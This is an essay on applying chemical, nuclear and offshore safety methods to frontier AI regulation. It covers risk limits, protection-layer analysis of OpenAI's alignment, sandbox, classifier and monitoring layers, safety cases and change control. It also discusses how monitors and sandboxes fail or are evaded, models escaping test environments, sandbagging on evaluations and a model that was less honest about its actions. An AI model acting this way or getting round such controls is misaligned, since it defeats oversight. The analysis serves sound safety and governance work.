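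Because estimates are this unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would use the limit as only one input when setting a capability threshold, alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design. An estimate above the limit could also trigger a warning to the company's board or the regulator, or further outside testing. Koessler and colleagues recognise that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and suggest asking different assessors about each step of an attack, so that no single assessor can control the total estimate.

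The law would also have to specify what the limit covers. American rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the permitted total about the same. If an AI law allowed each developer a fixed amount of risk, the total would grow with every new developer. The regulator could instead set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers, though established companies would probably fight for the largest shares. The limit would also need a time period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business year but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

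### Who should set the limit

At present, AI developers set their own risk limits. None of the 12 in Stelling and colleagues' study documented a process for deciding how much risk to accept, and almost none mentioned outside guidance. Yet most of the people who would die in a major accident are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits. The British regulator HSE notes in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* that people increasingly rely on regulators for reassurance about how companies protect them.

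In British industrial safety law, Parliament chose the words "reasonably practicable", the courts had already given them a meaning, and HSE published the numerical limits as guidance. This division of work suits a field in which the numbers need regular revision. But chemical accidents are mostly local, while an AI accident could kill people anywhere, and the choice of how much of that risk to accept is more political than technical. A legislature should therefore set the upper limit on the risk of the worst events and vote on any increase. The regulator could translate that limit into capability thresholds and update them as evidence improves. Each developer would then have to show that it had taken every reasonably practicable measure to reduce the risk further below the limit.

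## Counting protection layers when the hazard can adapt

Chemical companies often show that a process meets a risk limit by listing its safeguards and multiplying the chances that each one fails. This method is called layers of protection analysis, or LOPA. It is quicker than a full quantitative risk assessment, and AI developers already describe their safeguards as layers. But the multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and a hazard that can plan may look for ways to defeat them all.

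### Three safeguards on a chlorine tank

Engineers use LOPA to analyze one accident scenario at a time. They start with an initiating event, the fault that begins the sequence, then count the protection layers, each of which could stop the sequence by itself. They rate each layer by its probability of failing when needed.

Suppose a control fault begins to overfill a chlorine tank once in ten years. An alarm should prompt an operator to stop the flow, but this fails 1 time in 10. A separate automatic valve should then close, and it fails 1 time in 100. If chlorine escapes anyway, a scrubber in the sealed building should absorb it, and that fails 1 time in 10. The frequency of a release into the open air is

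0.1 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 a year.

The company compares this with its target for the scenario and adds another layer if the figure is too high.

Two of the method's originators, writing in Bridges, Dowell and Massello's *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (2026), expect the result to be right only to an order of magnitude, and only if the company follows the rules. The layers must be independent and auditable. According to the consultancy Primatech, auditable means that the company can check periodically that each layer works and achieves its stated failure rate.

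A layer's rating has to include everything that could disable it. Bridges and colleagues give the example of pressure relief valves, which failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time at the sites that supplied data. Workers had left a nearby isolation valve closed about 1% to 4% of the time, which made the relief valve useless. The committee writing the industry's guidelines decided that such a relief valve should count as failing 1 time in 10 until the site proved otherwise or installed something more reliable. By the same rule, the rating of an AI misuse filter would have to include the times when staff switch it off, as Anthropic did for the tests that ended in break-ins.

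Companies often take failure rates from a handbook and never check them against their own equipment. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes what British regulators found when they reviewed LOPA studies from fuel depots after the Buncefield explosion of 2005, in which a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour ignited. Some studies estimated the chance of ignition from data on offshore blowouts. One engineer did not know where his company's human error rates came from, only that the company had always used them.

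### When one cause defeats several layers

The same review found that some safeguards that looked separate were not. A depot might count two alarms as two layers even though both relied on the same valve to stop the flow, so a stuck valve would defeat both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. People can be a common cause too, so Bridges and colleagues let a company count any one work group, such as an operations shift, only once per scenario.

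In the chlorine example, one crew might maintain the alarm, the valve and the scrubber. If the crew does poor work, all three could be out of order at once. The effect on the result depends on how often that happens.

| How the layers fail | All three fail together | Releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 1 time in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Bad maintenance disables all three 1 time in 1,000, otherwise independently | About 1 time in 900 | About 1 in 9,000 a year |
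| The alarm and scrubber fail whenever the valve does | 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1,000 a year |

The last row is the worst case, because the three layers cannot all fail together more often than the most reliable one, the valve, fails alone. A release is then a hundred times as likely as in the original calculation, although no individual layer has become less reliable. In the middle row, a shared cause that operates only 1 time in 1,000 makes a release about eleven times as likely.

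According to Bridges and colleagues, a company cannot use LOPA if the layers are not independent, and has to draw a fault tree or event tree that shows the connections. The international standard for safety instruments is a little more lenient. Chambers and Pearson explain that it suggests two layers may share a component if that component is much less likely to fail than the rest of each layer, though they think a company would find this hard to demonstrate.

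Nuclear engineers also use diversity, for instance by backing up an electric pump with a steam-driven one so that a power cut does not stop both. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends the nuclear industry's principles of independence, diversity and redundancy to AI developers, but warns that many of the industry's specific measures do not carry over. This protection is harder to achieve in software. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an older experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently by different people still failed together, and reports that AI safeguards also tend to fail together, for reasons nobody has identified.

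The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the two extremes for ten safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. All ten would fail at once 1 time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, and 1 time in 10 if their failures always coincided. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. The comparison was theoretical, so it gives no failure rates.

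A crude safeguard that fails for unrelated reasons can add more protection than a reliable one that shares the first safeguard's weaknesses. If the first safeguard fails 1 time in 100, adding an equally reliable one with the same weaknesses leaves the failure rate at 1 in 100. Adding one that fails 1 time in 5, for unrelated reasons, reduces the combined rate to 1 in 500.

### A hazard that searches

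A plant can rely on the failure rates in LOPA because they are averages over faults that arise without regard to the safeguards. But a person trying to misuse a model chooses which faults the safeguards will face. A model trying to get out of a test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July before the intrusion into Hugging Face, may also choose them.

Suppose there are 10,000 distinct ways to attack an AI system, and each of three safeguards misses a tenth of them, independently of the others. An attack picked at random gets past all three 1 time in 1,000, as multiplying the miss rates predicts. But that means ten of the attacks always work. Someone who tries one attack after another will find one of the ten after about 900 attempts on average, and can then use it every time. The safeguards' statistical independence makes the search longer but doesn't prevent it from succeeding.

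Even the worst case in the table does not cover this situation, because it assumes that the best layer fails only 1 time in 100. That layer may fail almost every time against an attack chosen to defeat it. The initiating event also has no stable frequency. An equipment fault may occur once in ten years, but an attacker can make thousands of attempts in a day or wait until a safeguard is down for maintenance.

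The best defence against an attacker who keeps searching for a way past the safeguards is to end the search early. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and a monitor shuts the attacker out after 50 attempts, the chance that any of them succeeded is only about 5%. The number of attempts an attacker gets is therefore as important as the share that each safeguard misses. Lockouts are much less useful when the attacker can open new accounts, or can practise on a private copy of an open-weight model with similar weaknesses.

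The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends multiple independent layers of protection for general-purpose AI, but says they are unlikely to be enough on their own because they focus on preventing accidents. That seems right, though some layers withstand deliberate attacks much better than others.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers that the company relies on for safety. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Sandboxing restricts the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Blocking safeguards check users' requests and the model's actions, and stop dangerous ones. Monitoring looks for abnormal behaviour so that someone can intervene. An engineer applying layer of protection analysis (LOPA) would mainly ask whether each layer would still work if the model itself were the hazard.

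Alignment consists of the model's own behaviour, so it would not count as a layer when the initiating event is the model doing something its developers did not intend. In that case, alignment has already failed. Counting it would repeat a mistake that Chambers and Pearson describe at fuel depots, some of which claimed credit for an alarm on the tank gauge when the initiating event was a failure of that gauge. Better alignment is very valuable because it makes the initiating event less frequent, but it does not add a barrier after that event. Alignment can count as a layer when the initiating event is a criminal's request, since the model may refuse. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, had criticized earlier company and national frameworks for relying on adjustments to the model, which they compared to "the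 fox guarding the henhouse".

Sandboxing is the most independent of the four, because a network with no internet connection stays disconnected whatever the model's goals are. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits the model's privileges, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a perimeter that cuts off the whole cluster. But these barriers are mostly software, and software has flaws. The better a model is at finding those flaws, the more likely a sandbox is to fail, so the risk rises with each more capable model unless the sandbox improves too. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

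The blocking safeguards are separate from the model they guard, so the model cannot simply ignore them. But many are AI classifiers, which can be misled by unfamiliar wording or by a harmful task split into harmless-looking pieces. A classifier is also less independent of the model if the same company trains both with similar data and methods.

Monitoring has the least obvious dependence. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI's monitors include AI models that read the monitored model's reasoning and examine its use of tools. OpenAI acknowledges that this works only to the extent that the model's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. Monitoring has become less reliable for some recent models, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες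 ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. This layer may therefore weaken while the others come under more strain.

A monitor also has to lead to action in time. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a containment failure at OpenAI on 20 September. The monitoring system detected the failure within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent points.

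In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every request to a model must carry the number of an authorised job. Once someone cancels the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests. This is close to an automatic trip in a chemical plant, which shuts the process down when its own power or signal fails. The stop is fairly independent, since it does not rely on the model or on the code that individual researchers write. The decision to use it is much less independent of the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that someone or something must first decide to stop the job, and that OpenAI has published no independent results on how well the system performs.

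The whole scheme is weak on auditing. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the industry's safety testing still takes place inside the companies. An outside engineer cannot currently confirm a failure rate for any of OpenAI's four layers.

The risk of a common-cause failure may also be growing. In August, OpenAI said it expected its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so that the safeguards would improve along with the models. This is reasonable because people cannot read everything that thousands of agents do. But if closely related models test the sandbox, run the classifiers and review the alerts, a flaw they all share could defeat all three layers, so an engineer who treated the models as one work group would count those layers as one.

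By these rules, a misaligned model in training faces perhaps two protection layers, the sandbox and a weaker layer that combines monitoring and Control Room. It faces fewer once OpenAI's employees start using it for practical work. The model then has access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring, the layers that depend most on AI behaving well.

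### Rating attackers instead of failures

Industry has long had to deal with people who want to cause a disaster, and it does not use LOPA for them. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safety, which concerns harm a system does to its surroundings, from security, which concerns harm the surroundings do to the system. Security assessors at a chemical plant typically consider who might attack and with what skills and equipment, how vulnerable the site is to such an attack, and how bad the result would be. They do not estimate a failure rate for the attacker. The United States had separate rules on terrorism at chemical plants from 2007 until Congress let them lapse in 2023.

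In nuclear power, the regulator defines a "design basis threat", a set of attackers with stated numbers, weapons and inside help, which the plant must be able to defeat. Mock attacks test whether it can. This approach avoids having to estimate the probability of an attack. It also makes explicit that the safety claim covers only attackers no stronger than those described.

An AI regulator could write similar descriptions. One might describe a novice with a week and a public account, and another a criminal group with a month, money for many accounts and a capable open-weight model. A third would describe the developer's own model, with a stated amount of computing power and full knowledge of the sandbox's code. The developer would have to show that its safeguards hold against each one.

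The precedent is weakest for the third description. Intelligence agencies can say roughly what a terrorist group can do, and those abilities change slowly. A developer has to contain a model whose abilities it has not fully measured and which may be better at breaking into computers than anything used to test the sandbox. OpenAI sensibly has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape, but the next model may be stronger than they are. The regulator would need to revise the description with each major model and add a margin for abilities the tests missed.

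### Removing the hazard

A more radical response is to have less to guard. *Guidelines for Initiating Events and Independent Protection Layers*, from the American chemical engineers' safety centre (CCPS), treats inherent safety, which eliminates a scenario or fundamentally reduces the hazard, as a category of its own. A water company that disinfects with bleach instead of chlorine gas has no tank of gas for an attacker to release, however the attacker adapts.

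AI developers have some options of this kind, such as leaving detailed information on dangerous pathogens out of the training data, or giving an agent permission to read a company's payment records but no means of making a payment. Dung and Mai discuss a more ambitious example, the "Scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. It would explain observations and answer questions with stated uncertainty, without pursuing goals of its own. If it worked, there would be no agent trying to escape. But it would need new training methods, and Dung and Mai say much research is needed to learn whether it can be combined with current methods of building models.

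Limiting a model's overall ability would be like keeping less chlorine on site. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities and raising the limits as safety techniques improve. The leaders did not specify how the limits would be enforced.

Inherently safer design is hard to apply to AI because the dangerous capability is often what customers are paying for. A water company can replace chlorine without losing customers, since they only want clean water. But customers do pay for a model that finds flaws in software, and the same ability lets it attack a network. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of building only systems as capable as those of 2010, which would be safe but which hardly any developer would agree to. Inherently safer design is therefore most promising for limiting access and permissions, because a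 particular customer can often do without the dangerous ones.

### Testing against a stated attacker

If the hazard has to stay, adversarial testing can at least measure how well the safeguards work against a particular attacker. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test of whether automated attackers could extract a model's hidden reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy. The attackers adapted their methods as they went. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

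This is much better evidence than a general assurance, but it is the company's own figure. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. One method may also work far more often than the average, and a real attacker would use that one.

Showing that a failure is very rare takes many tests. If a safeguard survives n independent attempts without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A developer claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 would therefore need about 30,000 attempts, all unsuccessful. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers like those in the test. If the attacker is the model itself, it may also recognise that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines from September,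 developers should track this recognition and set levels at which it blocks further work.

### Using the method for AI

LOPA still works reasonably well for ordinary mistakes. Suppose an agent misreads an instruction and starts to delete a customer database. A limit on its permissions might block the deletion, a person who has to confirm it might refuse, and a backup might restore the data if both failed. The misreading is unlikely to make any of these safeguards fail, and the agent is not trying to get round them. A developer could test each one, record the results and multiply the failure rates, as the chlorine plant does.

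For deliberate attacks, by a person or by a model, a regulator should not accept a failure rate calculated by multiplying the rates of the separate layers. It could still require the developer to list the scenarios and layers and look for shared causes of failure, since this is how a reviewer would discover that the same model runs three safeguards. The failure rate should come from testing all the layers together against a specified attacker, with a specified number of attempts before someone intervenes. A developer that has only tested the layers separately has no basis for claiming that together they work better than the best one alone. Against a kind of attacker it has not tested, it may not be able to claim that they work even as well as the best layer did in testing.

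It would also be reasonable to require at least one layer that involves no AI judgement, such as a missing network connection or a limit on what an agent's account can do. This would be easiest during training, when the model can work offline. It would be hardest when employees want to use the model on the company's own systems, and a regulator might have to restrict the model to systems where the developer could tolerate damage.

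## Writing and judging a safety case

A safety case has to explain to a regulator why a test result, such as how often safeguards stopped a given attacker, makes an AI model safe enough to release. British oil platforms cannot operate without a safety case, and some AI developers now say they are writing safety cases for their models.

### Scope, objectives, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. The objectives define "safe enough". The evidence includes test results, expert judgements and records of how the developer built the system. The arguments explain why this evidence shows that the system meets the objectives. A reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until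 the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

The argument is the part of a safety case most often missing from what AI developers publish. Their system cards mostly report test results. A company can also follow its safety framework faithfully and still release a dangerous model if it set the framework's thresholds too high. Buhl and colleagues therefore say that a safety case must justify the framework as well as show that the developer followed it.

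Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation, the main claim is a "goal" at the top, a "strategy" explains how it is divided into smaller goals, and each branch ends in a "solution", a reference to data or a test report. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. A reviewer who disagrees with the conclusion can point to the branch that fails, which is much harder with a 200-page report.

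### A small case for one model

Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, trained with 10^26 FLOP. Anyone with a free online account can use it through a programming interface, and an AI assistant refers suspected misuse to staff. They offer the sketch as an illustration and don't claim that it would be sufficient. Cut down to biological weapons and written as a tree, it could look like this:

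- Goal 1: In this setting, the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million a year.
  - Strategy: argue that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, whoever uses it.
    - Goal 2: A model that cannot do tasks A, B and C cannot give serious help with a biological weapon. Solution: the report of a consultation with named experts, who chose these tasks as red lines.
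    - Goal 3: This model cannot do A, B or C. Solutions: the developer's evaluation report, including the test scripts, and a report by outside testers.
    - Goal 4: The model will stay below the red lines for as long as the case is in force. Solution: a forecast of how far better prompts, tools and further training could improve it.

This is called an inability argument. Goal 4 depends on assumptions that the developer has to state in the scope. The sketch includes a margin for one year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for additional training with roughly a tenth of the original compute. For this model, a tenth is 10^25 FLOP, equal to the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Once improvements have used up the margin, the developer must write a new case.

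### The step the evidence cannot support

Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get the model to do one of the red-line tasks, and it fails every time. They can then be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But Goal 1 is about deaths in a year, so the developer needs something like this calculation:

attacks a year = serious attempts a year × chance that the model succeeds × chance that its success leads to an attack

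With 100 serious attempts a year and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the model would succeed once in ten years. To meet the objective, fewer than one in a million of those successes would have to lead to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and no one has evidence for a figure like that. If 1 in 1,000 successes led to such an attack, the success rate would have to be below 1 in a million. Showing this would take about 3 million attempts without a success.

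The developer could object that this calculation treats ability as luck. A model that lacks the knowledge for a task will fail however many people ask. This is a fair point, but the case then depends on how sure the developer is that its tests found everything the model can do. Say there is a 1% chance that they missed the ability, because the prompts were poor or because the model recognised the test and underperformed. Say also that a model with the ability would cause such an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. The risk from this possibility alone is

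0.01 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million a year,

which is ten times the objective. The developer would have to be more than 99.9% sure of its tests, when, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, experts disagree significantly about whether such tests are valid.

Goal 2 is probably even weaker, because it depends entirely on the experts' choice of tasks. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that developers have not rigorously justified their numerical thresholds and that several models together might cause a catastrophe. A user might get help with task A from a competitor's model and need this one only for a task the experts left off the list.

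Buhl and colleagues suggest that early safety cases use looser objectives, such as staying below a capability threshold. The evidence can come much closer to supporting such a case if the regulator sets the threshold low enough. If regulators let developers claim a risk of 1 in 10 million based on a few thousand tests, developers would learn to write numbers that nobody believes.

### When the model has the ability

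Inability arguments stop working as models improve. Developers whose models have broken into outside organisations during tests can hardly argue that those models are unable to attack a network. Buhl and colleagues describe three alternatives from earlier work by Clymer and colleagues. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model reliably won't cause such harm, and in a deference argument, the developer relies on other AI systems to verify this.

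In 2024, Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting any of the three. Because a model may behave differently when tested, the evidence may have to come from inside the model or from its training process, and developers did not understand their models well enough to provide it. Buhl and colleagues conclude that developers should not deploy a sufficiently advanced model until they can write an adequate safety case. Placing the burden of proof on the developer makes the most difference here, because gaps in knowledge about a model become reasons not to release it.

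### Acceptance before operation

Under UK offshore law, a platform cannot start operating until the regulator accepts its safety case, so the regulator has the power to act on a bad one. The operator of a new production platform notifies the regulator of the design before submitting the case, while the operator can still change it. HSE publishes the principles for assessing offshore safety cases and the procedures for handling them, so operators can check their drafts against the principles inspectors use, and outsiders can judge the inspectors' decisions by the same standard.

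Specialist inspectors assess the case at the operator's expense. At the current rate of £332 an hour, 2,000 hours of work would cost £664,000. A large AI developer could easily afford this, but the regulator might struggle to hire inspectors who could earn far more at the companies they inspect. After the regulator accepts the case, the operator is still the duty holder and remains responsible if the platform later explodes.

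The United States has begun to review AI models before release, but the White House has said it will keep the review framework secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes a June executive order under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days beforehand. De Mooy accepts that such reviews are reasonable in principle, but argues that without published thresholds, time limits and clear outcomes they amount to official discretion. American export controls have long combined public thresholds with classified assessment methods. An AI regulator could similarly publish the questions a safety case must answer and keep the test items secret, which would also stop developers from training their models on them.

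Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. According to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, each company should have an external auditor and an independent board committee, but the accord does not set technical standards for the audit or name a federal agency to supervise compliance. It also does not require anyone to accept a safety case before release, so a company could release a model even if its auditor judged the safety case worthless.

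The six months that offshore operators must allow for assessment would be a long time for an AI developer. Less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had a successor ready for a release decision. Nuclear regulators reduce the delay by commenting on early drafts while the company is still designing the plant. An AI regulator could do the same during training, leaving only the final evaluations for the last few weeks. Buhl and colleagues suggest an interim stage in which developers submit safety cases but the regulator cannot block a release. This would give the regulator's staff practice, but the law should set an end date for the stage, since companies would have little reason to give it up later.

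### Templates, promises and OpenAI's guidelines

The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since published sketches and templates, including an inability argument for cyberattacks and a control argument. AI developers can copy these, but no British law requires them to submit a safety case.

Some developers have promised to write safety cases or something similar. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that contained this commitment. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each judged their own cases. Google DeepMind's plan named internal councils as reviewers. Under OpenAI's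 *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes an earlier requirement. Developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power because each level of capability brings new complexity.

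The technical guidelines cover the model's alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express, developers should clean their training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in a task to get a reward. The automated graders that score the model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions. Developers should keep unalterable records of what agents did. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that an affected run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for instance to train or grade another model.

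Under the operational guidelines, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. IT之家 lists a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but the research head may then be approving a document he or she is responsible for. Buhl and colleagues recommend that different parts of the company write, review and stress-test the case.

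Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. His doubt about the list seems right. Tamper-proof records and vetoes are good practices, but a safety case also needs an estimate of the risk that remains with them in place and a reason why that risk is acceptable.

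According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI recently cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission. This is evidence that internal review can stop a release. However, a model that misleads its users is also a poor product, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the decision as part of the normal course of business. A dangerous model that customers wanted would be a harder test of internal review.

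By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company still makes these judgements itself. At the end of November, Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, but someone must have the authority to find a demonstration inadequate.

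### A justification written after the fact

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the engineering field that developed safety cases, argue that most AI safety cases start too late. These cases justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that the developer tested it and found no unacceptable problem. Engineers call an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and the tests before release are only part of the argument. In their field, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired.

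Feakins and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of weapons-related knowledge. The case starts with the training data, which contain some dangerous information that the developer cannot completely remove. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse harmful requests, finds that this is imperfect, and then also trains it to reason about safety rules before it answers. At each step, the developer records the risk that remains, and a named person either accepts that risk or pays for more work. They cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the last of these techniques reduced scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. In a whole-life case, the developer would have to record who accepted the remaining risk and why.

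They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one template, no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". The biological example above makes a similar jump from failed tests to a yearly probability of mass death.

OpenAI's guidelines partly answer the complaint, because they begin during training. But The Indian Express notes that they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and public deployment. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, since decisions at one stage affect the others. If a developer's training method makes a model's reasoning unreadable, monitoring will be weaker for as long as anyone uses the model, and a reviewer who sees only the release case cannot undo that.

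The criticism is somewhat unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend that developers build the case during design and keep it up to date after release. A whole-life case would also achieve less than the criticism implies. An aerospace engineer can calculate how a thicker blade changes the chance that an engine fails, but AI developers have no way to calculate how removing a million training documents changes the chance of an attack. A regulator could learn a lot about the company from a record of careful decisions, but that record would not supply the missing evidence for Goal 1.

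### Paper safety

Engineers have worried about useless safety cases for much longer. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official Nimrod Review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and that they missed the danger a careful case should have found. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, argues that the format encourages confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

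Feakins and colleagues report a related objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort how people think about the risk, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that "paper safety" results from doing safety cases badly. They recommend keeping a hazard log, a running list of known hazards and the actions needed to control them.

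This reply is true, but it lets a defender dismiss any bad safety case as not a proper one. A company with a release date will be tempted to write a bad one. One remedy is to write the argument and the red lines before running the final tests, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. Another is to pay a separate team to argue that the model is unsafe. Clymer and colleagues proposed reviewing such a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. The ministry's reasons are worth examining, but its rejection doesn't show that an opposing team would fail to find errors. OpenAI's guidelines include a milder version, in which staff imagine how a run could go wrong and record their dissents before it starts.

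There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on this lack of evidence by Habli, who was later one of the critics discussed above. Major accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of industries with and without safety cases, and those industries differ in many other ways. Most surveyed practitioners consider safety cases effective, but they have a financial interest in them.

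The argument for using safety cases in AI therefore rests mainly on the lack of a better option. Regulators cannot yet write a list of tests that would make a frontier model safe, and only a handful of companies would bear the cost of writing cases. Regulators can limit the damage from a persuasive but mistaken case by also imposing fixed rules, such as a ban on live internet access during training. Buhl and colleagues support this combination and suggest turning the best practices from safety cases into rules for later models of similar ability. Feakins and colleagues criticize a similar proposal by Clymer and colleagues, arguing that fixed standards lose the flexibility that justifies safety cases. For models well behind the frontier, losing some flexibility seems acceptable if the rules are ones a small company can follow and an inspector can check.

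### Grounds for rejecting a case

A refusal is easier to defend if the regulator has published its grounds in advance. A reviewer should send an AI safety case back if any of the following is true:

- The model that the developer tested differs from the one it wants to use, or the case doesn't say who will have access and with which tools.
- The objective is only that the developer followed its own framework.
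- A claim rests on a test result without an explanation of why the result supports it.
- A stated probability is much smaller than the evidence can support, or ignores the chance that the argument itself is wrong.
- The testers had less time, computing power or freedom to modify the model than a serious attacker would have.
- The developer did not check whether the model recognised the tests.
- The case begins with the final evaluations and contains nothing about decisions made during training.
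- The case contains no failed tests, unresolved hazards or dissenting opinions. A developer that found none probably did not look hard enough.
- The people who approved the case also wrote it, or the developer will not let the reviewer repeat a sample of the tests.
- Nobody has signed for the remaining risk.
- The case does not list the events that would make it invalid, such as the theft of the weights or a new way round the safeguards.

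## Controlling changes and renewing the safety case

A regulator accepts a safety case for a particular system in a particular use, so a change to either can undermine the case. Chemical plants and oil platforms change slowly enough that engineers can assess each modification in advance, and a review of the whole case every five years is useful. AI developers change their models far more often, and some important changes happen without any decision by the developer.

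### A temporary hose at a chemical plant

In the United States, OSHA's process safety standard requires employers to have a written procedure for managing changes to a hazardous process, including its chemicals, equipment and operating instructions. Before any change, the procedure must cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, the changes it requires to operating instructions, how long it will last, and who must authorise it.

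Suppose a chlorine plant wants to run a temporary hose around a faulty valve. An engineer explains why the hose can withstand the pressure and the chlorine, and what would happen if it burst. Someone rewrites the operating instructions, a manager signs the form, and an end date keeps the hose from being left in place indefinitely. Before restarting, the employer must train the staff and contractors whose work the change affects. If the change is big enough to alter the plant's written safety information, the employer must also carry out a pre-startup review to confirm, before any chlorine goes back in, that the equipment matches its design and that the procedures and training are complete.

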